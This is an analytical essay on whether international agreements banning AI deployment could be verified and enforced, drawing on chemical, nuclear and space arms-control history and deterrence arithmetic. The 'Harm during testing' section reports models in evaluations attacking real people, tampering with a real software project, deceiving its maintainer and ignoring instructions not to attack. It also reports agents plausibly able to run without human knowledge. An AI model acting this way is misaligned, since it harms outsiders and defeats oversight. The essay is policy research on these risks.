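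Fear of retaliation best explains when gas was and wasn't used, and it was probably enough because gas offered so little military advantage. Moral aversion seems to have been decisive in a few cases, such as Roosevelt's. A ban on using AI for something with modest benefits might hold for the same reasons. If the banned use could decide a war, the ban is more likely to fare like the submarine rules than like the Geneva Protocol.

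States eventually stopped relying on a ban on use alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession, as the Biological Weapons Convention already did. Unlike the earlier treaty, it has a permanent inspectorate. By July 2023, its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Possession bans have not ended cheating either. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and, according to international investigators, later used chemical weapons again. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the United States has repeatedly raised concerns about Russian compliance with both conventions. But the chemical convention removed most of the world's stocks, which the Geneva Protocol had not done in seventy years.

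### What went with compliance

The table sets the five agreements beside the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What stayed lawful | How parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using chemical and biological weapons in war | Developing, making and storing them | No agreed method | Large stockpiles; restraint in Europe; use against victims who could not reply |
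| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Military support for science; all weapons elsewhere | Inspection of any station at any time | No known military base |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Building and storing them on the ground | Tracking of launches and satellites | No known violation; Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit |
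| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Placing weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | Missile submarines and listening devices | Observation, then consultation | No known violation |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences, some tests, location of large radars | One small defence each; laboratory research; stored interceptors | Satellites | One serious violation, found and reversed; American withdrawal in 2002 |
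| New START, 2011 | Deployed strategic warheads, and launchers | Stored warheads | Data exchange and inspections, until 2020–23 | Limits broadly kept; large reserves; expiry in 2026 |

None of the table's bans on use or placement stopped states from developing a weapon they wanted. The ABM Treaty slowed the development of some kinds of missile defence, but it did so by restricting tests as well as deployment. Nobody seems to have built missiles for the seabed, probably because submarines were better.

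Low military value made compliance easy in Antarctica, on the seabed and in orbit. It can't explain compliance with New START, which limited the weapons both governments valued most. Each side could count the other's missiles and was secure enough to tolerate the other slightly exceeding the limits, so neither had much to gain from cheating or to fear from the other's cheating. Inspectors helped, but both sides roughly kept to the limits for three years after Russia stopped exchanging data.

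The Geneva Protocol shows that publicizing violations is a poor substitute for punishing them. The governments that could have responded knew that Italy and Iraq had used chemical weapons, but they did not punish either country severely enough to make it stop. In both cases detection succeeded, but premise 4 of the supporters' argument, that the response to a violation will be credible and severe, did not hold.

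Six agreements are too few to separate these causes, particularly since Washington and Moscow dominated most of the six. The bans' good record also partly reflects what states chose to restrict, because governments rarely give up anything they expect to need. The United States gave up nuclear missiles on the seabed but refused to give up its listening devices there, and it abandoned the ABM Treaty when it came to want the defences the treaty forbade.

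## What an undeployed model can already do

The weapons treaties could mostly assume that a stored weapon did nothing for its owner until somebody moved it into position. Supporters of deployment agreements have to assume the same about models. Their premise 1 is that a secret model gives no decisive advantage before deployment, and their premise 3 is that rivals who detect deployment will have time to act. Drafters should count internal use as deployment, which would make premise 1 nearly true. But inspectors would then have to detect work that involves no customers, no product and perhaps only a few hundred chips.

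### Research inside the laboratory

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Using Claude to grade Claude's work is an obvious weakness, but a constant bias in the grading wouldn't explain such a steep rise.

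METR, an evaluation group that measures models' time horizons, tried to find out how much this speeds up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

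These figures allow a rough estimate of what a state could gain with no outside users. Suppose one state secretly uses AI for AI research while its rival honours a ban on doing so, and everything else that speeds up research helps both equally. After a year, the cheater would be ahead by

$$0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \times 12 \approx 8.6$$

months of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate of the acceleration varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, so the lead could be anything from one month to 18. For comparison, Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

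A lead of nine months would be valuable, but probably not decisive. It could become decisive if better models sped up research further, and the research then produced still better models. How far this can go depends on the parts of research that AI does not speed up. Kwa, a METR researcher, started a discussion of this limit in a post about Anthropic's growing output of code. If coding takes a share $p$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

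$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

When coding is half the work, making it ten times faster makes the whole job 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in coding alone can make the job more than twice as fast. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the post's assumptions and conclusion. The limit on the overall speedup rises as AI takes over other parts of the job. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

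METR does not think the feedback loop is dangerous yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Other states might not notice this kind of work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If each produced 50 tokens a second continuously, about 750 chips could run them all at the 2,000 tokens a second per chip assumed earlier. A verifier looking for a million copies of a model would miss these agents. Their experiments need many more chips, but the experiments are mostly training runs,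 which a deployment agreement permits.

METR had access that no rival government could expect, but it could publish only part of what it learned. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk assessors. A treaty could require such access at every large laboratory, but a government is unlikely to let a rival's evaluators into a laboratory that works for its army.

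### Discoveries that take hours

AI research yields benefits over months, which gives rivals at least some chance to learn of it, but a model may need only a few hours to make a single valuable discovery.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the "seed" numbers behind widely used American encryption standards came from. The National Security Agency had supplied them without explaining their origin, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee didn't mention the popular theory that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In under half an hour, Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

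Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and explained why it makes the standards more trustworthy. One theory required the NSA to have searched about $2^{70}$ seeds for one with a weakness, but choosing among clock times would have given it barely $2^{30}$ to search. The discovery therefore gave nobody a new attack, and Anthropic wrote in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that there was "no action to be taken".

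Two earlier results were closer to what a spy agency would want. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) noted that Anthropic had still not released the model. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the attack on HAWK took 60 hours and halved the strength of its keys, and that each result cost about $100,000. Strength is measured in powers of two, so halving the strength of a 128-bit key reduces an attack from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$, which a rich government could afford. Neither attack affected a system in use.

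Anthropic published its results, but a government that found a similar flaw in a cipher its rivals relied on would probably keep it secret. Sampling checks on data centres would rarely detect such work. One copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second would produce 90,000 tokens in half an hour, or 15 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each. A verifier who reviewed 0.1 per cent of exchanges would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of seeing any of them. The government would still have the discovery if it later deleted the model.

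These cases show that a hidden model can give its owner an advantage before anyone has time to respond. They provide much less evidence about military power. In 1941 British codebreakers gave the commander on Crete detailed warning of the German airborne invasion, and he still lost the island. If a model designed a better drone in an afternoon, its owner would have only the drawings, and would still need to build or convert factories, buy motors and explosives, make thousands of drones and train crews. Rivals would have months or years to notice these preparations, even if they never learned that an AI had designed the drone.

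Cyberattacks take less time, because the product is software. A state could use a hidden model to collect flaws in a rival's power grid and military networks, then exploit them all on one day. But a blackout doesn't occupy territory or stop missile submarines from retaliating. To gain a decisive advantage, the state would have to cripple the rival's ability to respond for long enough that the state's existing forces could exploit it. That is possible, but much harder than finding a flaw.

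### Harm during testing

A model can also do harm before anyone has decided to deploy it. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. Its *Incident Report* says the institute had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to tamper with a real software project and deceive its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm.

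The testers had connected the model to the internet and switched off its cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not use it under these conditions. But tests for dangerous capabilities often need them, and a capability ceiling would require more of these tests.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm somebody, but it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. Even with an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked after giving the right answer when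 asked. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays, possibly in part because it suspected it was being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told that it was a simulation with no internet access. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search missed the relevant records. A foreign inspector without those records would probably not have found it any sooner.

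People who fear losing control of AI see such incidents as a reason to limit training itself. The case for deployment agreements depends on deterring governments from using a hidden model. If a model acts against its developer's wishes, no government chose this, and threatening the state with sanctions does not deter the model. A model in reinforcement learning may also write code and use tools during training, so a rule that applies only after training could come too late.

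Scher and colleagues add that developers can't inspect a model's weights to learn what it will do in a new situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. They expect the harder alignment problems to appear only in models so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Their treaty therefore aims to stop progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. Evaluators have begun to see early versions of the problem. METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge.

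Kaplan's fear of unsupervised self-improvement comes from the same uncertainty about alignment. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warns that if models built their successors by themselves, rare alignment failures could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

Supporters of deployment agreements can reply that the remedy is safer testing. AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and a treaty could require such precautions for every test of a powerful model. A limit on training would not have prevented these incidents either, unless it had come into force before the developers trained the models involved.

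Whether that reply works depends on how capable the models become. Careful isolation is probably enough for models that people can still catch and switch off, as AISI did in July. It would be a poor defence against a model far better than its testers at finding holes in the isolation. If states expect to train such models, a deployment agreement would not deal with the risk of losing control of them.

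### From a training run to a million copies

Breakout from a deployment agreement would begin with a state that already has a trained model and the chips that trained it. The number of copies it could run, $N$, depends on the computation $C$ used in training, the length of the training run $T$, the computation per token $c$, and the speed of each copy $r$:

$$N = e \times \frac{C}{T \, c \, r}.$$

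Here $e$ is how efficiently the chips run the model compared with how efficiently they trained it.

Developers don't publish the size of their largest training runs, but $10^{27}$ FLOP is a reasonable guess for a frontier model in 2026. A run of that size lasting 100 days needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP a second, or some 290,000 H100s at the rate assumed earlier. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP to process each one, since each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. At 50 tokens a second, one copy needs $10^{14}$ FLOP a second. The training machines could therefore run about 1.2 million copies at once.

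That assumes the chips are as efficient at inference as they were at training. They may be much less efficient, because producing text one token at a time can leave the processor idle while data arrives from memory. At a quarter of the efficiency, the same machines would run about 290,000 copies.

The assumption of a trillion weights is probably the most outdated now. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run them. The rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip, used above for Anthropic's agents, fits a model that uses roughly a tenth as much computation per token. At that rate, 290,000 chips could run nearly 12 million copies.

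| Assumption about the model and chips | Copies | Multiple of Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights used per token, a quarter of training efficiency | 290,000 | 10 |
| A trillion weights used per token, full training efficiency | 1.2 million | 39 |
| 2,000 tokens a second per chip | 12 million | 390 |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because the table's copies write continuously, whereas Anthropic's agents probably spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish. A state would also have to keep some chips for other work. Even so, the lowest estimate is ten times the number of agents now working on a leading laboratory's main internal platform.

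An operator could switch its chips from training a model to running copies of it in less than a day. With 25 H100s holding each copy of the weights, 290,000 chips would form 11,600 groups. If every group that has the weights sends them to another group, the number of groups with a copy doubles each round, and 14 rounds are enough to reach them all. Over a slow ten-gigabit link, each round would take 27 minutes, for a total of just over six hours. The links inside a large data centre are much faster. The operator would also need software to serve the model, but it could lawfully prepare and test that beforehand.

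Breaking the orbital ban would take rocket launches, but switching from training to inference would not change the buildings, chips or electricity supply. A sensor like Kimpson's might detect the switch, if the agreement allowed such sensors in the building, but the owner could say that it was testing the model. For the detection to be evidence of a violation, the agreement would need to limit how many chips a test may use and for how long.

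The violation starts when the million copies begin running, but $t_b$ in the test for adequate verification ends only when the violation pays off. Suppose inspectors detect the new activity after three days and their governments need two weeks to agree on a response. The response would probably come too late to stop a cyberattack that the hidden model had prepared during testing. It might well come in time to stop a programme of AI research, since even a million copies would need months of experiments, and chips running copies aren't available to train a new model. It would certainly come in time if the copies were designing weapons that somebody still had to manufacture.

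Premise 3 therefore holds for some uses and fails for others. A treaty could make it more likely to hold by limiting how many chips one owner may connect, which would reduce the number of copies the owner could run, however capable the model was. Compute is also one of the easier things to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But a limit on chips would make large training runs harder too, so states would have to give up some of the freedom to train that made the agreement attractive.

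### A gap that widens in storage

The breakout calculation assumes a fixed stored model, but laboratories would keep training better models under a deployment agreement. If the agreement set a fixed capability ceiling, deployed models could not exceed it while undeployed ones continued to improve. The longer the agreement lasted, the larger the jump in deployed capability would be if it collapsed.

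The Next Web reports that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with an earlier pace of every seven. If the ceiling is a time horizon of $h_0$ and the best stored model starts there, after $t$ months its horizon will be

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. With a ceiling of eight hours and a doubling time of four months, the best stored model would reach 64 hours after a year and 512 hours after two, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time human work. At the older pace of seven months it would reach about 26 hours and 86 hours. Horizons are an imperfect measure of danger, but either pace would soon leave a large gap between what the agreement allowed in service and what a state could load onto its chips.

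When a long ban on deployment ended, hospitals, banks and electricity companies would face several years of improvements at once. If deployment had continued, they could have repaired weak software, trained staff and learned how the new models fail as each improvement arrived. A strict ceiling on deployment would also stop governments from using the best models to repair important systems, unless it made an exception for defence.

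A ban would probably also slow training by reducing the money available for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Companies that could not sell their best models would have less reason to train them unless governments paid, which they might do if they wanted a model in reserve. Governments would also be the buyers least interested in publishing the results.

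If both the United States and China keep training, each may have a stored model of similar quality, and if one broke the agreement by deploying its model, the other could respond just as fast. Critics sometimes overlook this and treat the gap between stored and legal models as a gap between rivals. A fast response might preserve the balance between the two countries, though it would be a dangerous way to do so. Countries without a strong model of their own could not respond this way.

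The best reply to the widening-gap argument is that institutions absorb new capability slowly. American factories had to rearrange their buildings and work to get most of the benefit of electric motors, which took roughly four decades after the first public power stations opened. Armies had tanks in 1916 and spent two decades working out how to use them. An army that received a far better model overnight would still have its old procedures, officers who did not trust the model, and equipment that could not connect to it. The army could not practise beforehand without breaking the agreement, since exercises with operational staff would count as deployment.

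Recent evidence on whether organisations are slow to adopt AI is mixed. Willison (2026) cites a Financial Times report from August that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. This suggests that many customers had no immediate use for the most capable model, though the price may simply have been too high. But You and Bye find that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing about as fast as it ever has at any company of their size, or faster, which is hard to reconcile with slow adoption in general.

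The reply is also weakest where breakout would be most dangerous. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so AI laboratories can evidently absorb new models quickly. A team that breaks into computer networks can also adopt a new model without reorganising an army. Slow absorption would probably give rivals years to respond to a secret model meant to transform an economy or a ground force, but it would give them little extra time against one used for hacking or AI research.

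## Whether a ban on use deters secret development

A state could benefit from a hidden model within days in a cyberattack and within months in AI research, so the case for a deployment agreement depends heavily on deterrence. Premises 4 and 5 of the supporters' argument are that rivals would answer a banned use with a damaging response, and that a state that can't benefit from using a secret model has no reason to build one. A simple calculation suggests that the threat could deter use but not development. The numbers are invented because nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the calculation shows which quantities matter.

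### When using a secret model does not pay

Suppose a state already holds a secret model and is considering a banned use. Let $G$ be its gain if the use succeeds, $L$ its loss if other states catch it in time, and $q$ the probability that they do. All values are relative to leaving the model alone. On average, the violation brings the state

$$(1-q)G - qL.$$

This is negative, so the threat deters the state, under the condition given earlier for premise 5, which in these letters is

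$$q > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

| Gain from success, $G$ | Loss if caught in time, $L$ | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

The second row might describe a violator that expects mild sanctions, and the third a violator that hopes for a near-decisive advantage. Sampling checks on data centres might have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a large project, but they would rarely have a 91 per cent chance of detecting a small one.

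Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a much lower figure from a game in which two rivals agree to pause AI development. In the main example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats receives 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond and 1.0 if its rival catches it and the race resumes. A cheater stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration.

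Gan points out that 68 per cent of breakouts would still succeed at that level of monitoring. The agreement is safe only if the rival weighs its choices as the game assumes. A government that wanted to stop 90 per cent of breakouts, in case its rival was reckless, would need about six times as much monitoring.

Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to comply. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, included them in a study at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the notation used here, if a compliant state faces a probability $f$ of a false accusation that costs it $F$, the condition becomes

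$$q > \frac{G+fF}{G+L}.$$

With $G$, $L$ and $F$ all at 100, a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation raises the required $q$ from 50 to 55 per cent. The effect could be larger for a ban on AI cyberattacks, because reviewers could mistake a security audit for an attack.

### What a model is worth in storage

Now suppose the threat works, and the state never uses its model while the agreement lasts. Premise 5 treats the model as wasted money. But the agreement might collapse, and the state would then be free to use it. Let $s$ be the probability that the agreement fails while the model is still useful, $H$ the value of having the model ready at that point, and $c$ the cost of developing it in secret. Secret development pays when

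$$sH > c.$$

If $s = 0.1$, $H = 100$ and $c = 5$, the model is worth 10 as a hedge and costs 5. Neither $q$ nor $L$ appears in this inequality, so the state would still do better to train the model and store it even if rivals doubled the punishment for banned uses or caught every one within an hour. Premise 5 is therefore false as a general rule. Lippitz and Strait had already listed hedging against the other side's abrogation as a reason for small treaty violations.

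A value of 0.1 for $s$ is not pessimistic, because an agreement with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a one in ten chance of failing within two years, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stored one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Relations can also change faster than anyone can train a model. Krass, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed in 1985 that détente can become confrontation "almost overnight". A state that started training only after the collapse would be months behind one with a stored model, so $H$ can be large.

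A state with a stored model can also choose when to cheat. Suppose rivals would normally catch a banned use 70 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent while a war elsewhere occupied their intelligence agencies. If the gain from undetected use ($G$) and the loss from being caught ($L$) are both 100, the state would lose 40 on average by using the model in normal times and gain 40 on average by using it during the war.

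Checks on training can change the result even if they are weak. Suppose the agreement prohibits the training run, other states detect it with probability $r$, and they then impose a penalty $P$. Secret development pays only when

$$sH > c + rP.$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $P = 25$, the expected cost rises from 5 to 12.5, while the hedge is still worth 10. The state would therefore do better not to start a secret run, even though seven in ten would escape detection. With the same $P$, any chance of detection above 20 per cent would be enough to make a secret run not worthwhile. But if the agreement permitted training, a discovered run would not be a breach, and $P$ would be close to zero however good the intelligence was.

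A 30 per cent chance of detection may not require much intrusion. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training runs would be extremely difficult to hide from inspectors who could question employees and examine the hardware. Whistleblowers, electricity records and spies might be enough for a 30 per cent chance without any inspectors.

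The result depends heavily on how long states expect the agreement to last. If $s$ were 0.2, the hedge would be worth 20, and other states would have to detect 60 per cent of secret runs to deter them. Doubts that an agreement will last can therefore be self-fulfilling, because they give each side a reason to train in secret, and discovering a secret run may end the agreement.

Inspections can also deter a state that is confident of hiding its work. American officials once expected the Soviet Union to stop any inspection from finding a violation. Lippitz and Strait argued at the time that inspections could still help, because a violator would have to pay more for concealment, for instance by spreading production over a wide area. In the example above, if secrecy raised $c$ from 5 to 11, the hedge would no longer be worth its cost even with no chance of detection.

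The best-known attempt to estimate a cheater's chances concerns an agreement far stricter than a ban on use. In Plan A, a scenario from AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips and audit each other's data centres. The project gives a secret programme less than a 10 per cent chance of victory and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. The low odds alone don't show this, because a gamble that fails nine times in ten can still be worth taking if the prize is more than nine times the loss. One reader objected that China would benefit from signing and cheating anyway, since the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get the same benefit by signing and complying, so the slowdown is a reason to sign rather than to cheat.

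The low odds in Plan A come from its control of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a programme using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under an agreement that permitted training, a state could use all its chips to train a model and store it, and would only need to keep the result secret.

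### Governments that detect a violation and do nothing

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that a state that is caught is also punished. In 1961, when the American debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect violations, Fred Iklé asked in *After Detection* (1961) what governments would do once they had detected one. He had worked on the question at the research organisation RAND for *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and he later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He argued that the prospect of detection does not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

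If governments respond to only a fraction $w$ of the violations they catch, deterrence requires $qw$, rather than $q$ alone, to exceed $G/(G+L)$. When $G$ and $L$ are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detection is enough if every detected violation draws a response. If the violator thinks its rivals would act on only half of what they found, the chance of a response falls to 40 per cent, and the violator expects to gain by cheating.

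*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the respectable reasons Iklé expected governments to have for inaction. The injured government may have long-term policies that seem more important than punishing one violation, and world opinion soon forgets. Economic and political sanctions also work better against cautious violators than against adventurous ones, who are the greater worry.

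Roberts adds two difficulties that had become clearer by 2001. A violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, as did East Asian states in Iraq's weapons. The accuser also has to convince its allies. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many allied governments did not believe it. Evidence of banned AI use would often be harder to show in public than a photograph of a missile site. It might be a few sampled transcripts, a change in a building's electricity use or the word of one defector.

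*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four sets of violations: Germany's after the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. The threat of detection and punishment prevented none of them, and only the dispute over the radar ended peacefully. Koch and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed, because they chose only cases of cheating. It can't show how many other violations the same threats prevented.

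The radar still illustrates Iklé's point well. When the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed, American officials thought such a radar very unlikely because they were almost certain to detect it. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet government also expected detection but assumed it could tolerate the American response. The assumption was wrong, though the United States took six years to prove it. Allied governments doubted that the violation was serious, and Koch and colleagues think those governments would have wavered if the treaty had given them a say.

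Whether a ban on use deters secret development probably depends most on how much each side cares. Germany wanted to restore its power, while Britain and France had tired of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles by 1927. The United States and China would be more evenly matched, and neither would easily ignore a violation that threatened its security. Smaller violations are harder to deter, because no single one would seem worth a confrontation.

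A government might also decline to respond to cheating because it fears what would follow. In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating can punish it only by resuming the race. In the main example, racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe and would otherwise give the country half of the strategic control, which is worth 4 in total. Resuming therefore recovers $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1.2$, while development and added risk subtract 0.8, so the threat is credible. But in the takeoff scenario on which Gan bases the paper, racing from the start carries an 80 per cent risk. Resuming would then recover only 0.4, less than the extra development cost of 0.6, so the country would rather let the cheater win and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

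In that scenario, safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, and monitoring becomes too expensive after about ten months. If racing carries a much smaller risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is hardly worth the cost of monitoring. The same problem would affect a deployment agreement whose main penalty was deploying a dangerous model in response. Greater fear of such models would make both governments want the agreement more, but it would also make them less willing to carry out the threat that enforces it.

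### When the violation weakens the punisher

Deterrence also assumes that the violator's rivals can still hurt it when they respond. A model powerful enough to tempt a state into cheating might remove some of that ability. Let $a$ be the fraction of the rivals' power to punish that the violator has destroyed or outgrown by the time they act. Its loss is then $(1-a)L$, and the condition becomes

$$q > \frac{G}{G+(1-a)L}.$$

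With $G$ and $L$ both at 100, the required chance of being caught rises as follows.

| Punishing power lost, $a$ | Loss the rivals can still impose | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 100% | 0 | No chance is enough |

A fast response matters more here than in ordinary arms control. A slow one comes after the violator has gained some of the benefit, and it may also be weaker.

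Nuclear strategists met this problem in the 1950s. Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence depends on the forces a country would have left after a surprise attack rather than those it has beforehand. Both superpowers then put missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how much a state would have to gain from a first strike before it would risk one. If retaliation would do the attacker 100 units of harm and the strike has a 10 per cent chance of preventing it, the gain from a successful strike must exceed 900 units, ignoring the resources spent preparing the attack. If the chance is 90 per cent, a gain of about 11 units is enough.

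The paper then argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent of the submarines, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That dominance is a strong assumption of the paper's model. A lead in AI research would not by itself let a country destroy its rival's submarines, though it might eventually help to find them. As an example, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. Even then, a navy would have to build and install the sensors, and its rivals would have some time to notice and adapt.

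Nuclear retaliation would be a poor deterrent against most violations even if it remained possible, because nobody would believe a threat to destroy cities over a laboratory's use of a banned model for research. Governments would have to rely on lesser punishments that they might carry out. If the prize is worth 1,000 to the violator and the credible punishment is a loss of only 25, the chance of being caught has to exceed 97 per cent to deter a violation.

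### Responses prepared in advance

Governments can raise $w$ by deciding what to do before anyone cheats. Koch and colleagues recommend choosing responses to the most likely violations in advance, even though a government may be embarrassed to reveal that it is planning for a partner to cheat. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on the development steps they would slow or pause when those signs appear. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks this could work without trust if cheating can be detected and the cheater would lose enough by it. Making the responses automatic would reduce hesitation, but the parties could still argue about whether a sign had appeared.

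Trade measures are the mildest of the serious options. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual agreement on the pace of AI. The same threat could help enforce an agreement. But $L$ includes only losses that a violator does not already suffer. Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it can't threaten to impose those restrictions later. If it relaxed them as part of an agreement, it could threaten to reimpose them within days. American officials would resist this, probably because it would also help China train AI models.

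Another response is for the injured state to deploy its own best model. Iklé called such a measure "restorative" because it returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. He doubted that it would deter much, because the violator gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off if it is caught. He preferred measures that would leave the violator worse off, such as a lasting increase in the injured state's military spending, but warned that the injured state would have to accept the expense and a more intense arms race.

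Iklé's objection is strongest when the violator never cared much for the agreement. In Gan's example, a restorative response alone deters cheating because each country values the agreement at 1.5 more than the race. If a state joined mainly to slow its rival and would lose only 5 when the agreement ended, a gain of 100 from cheating would tempt it unless its chance of being caught exceeded 95 per cent. Matching deployment therefore works best between states that both want the restriction to last. Because a state can respond this way only if it has a model ready, even an honest state has a reason to keep one in reserve.

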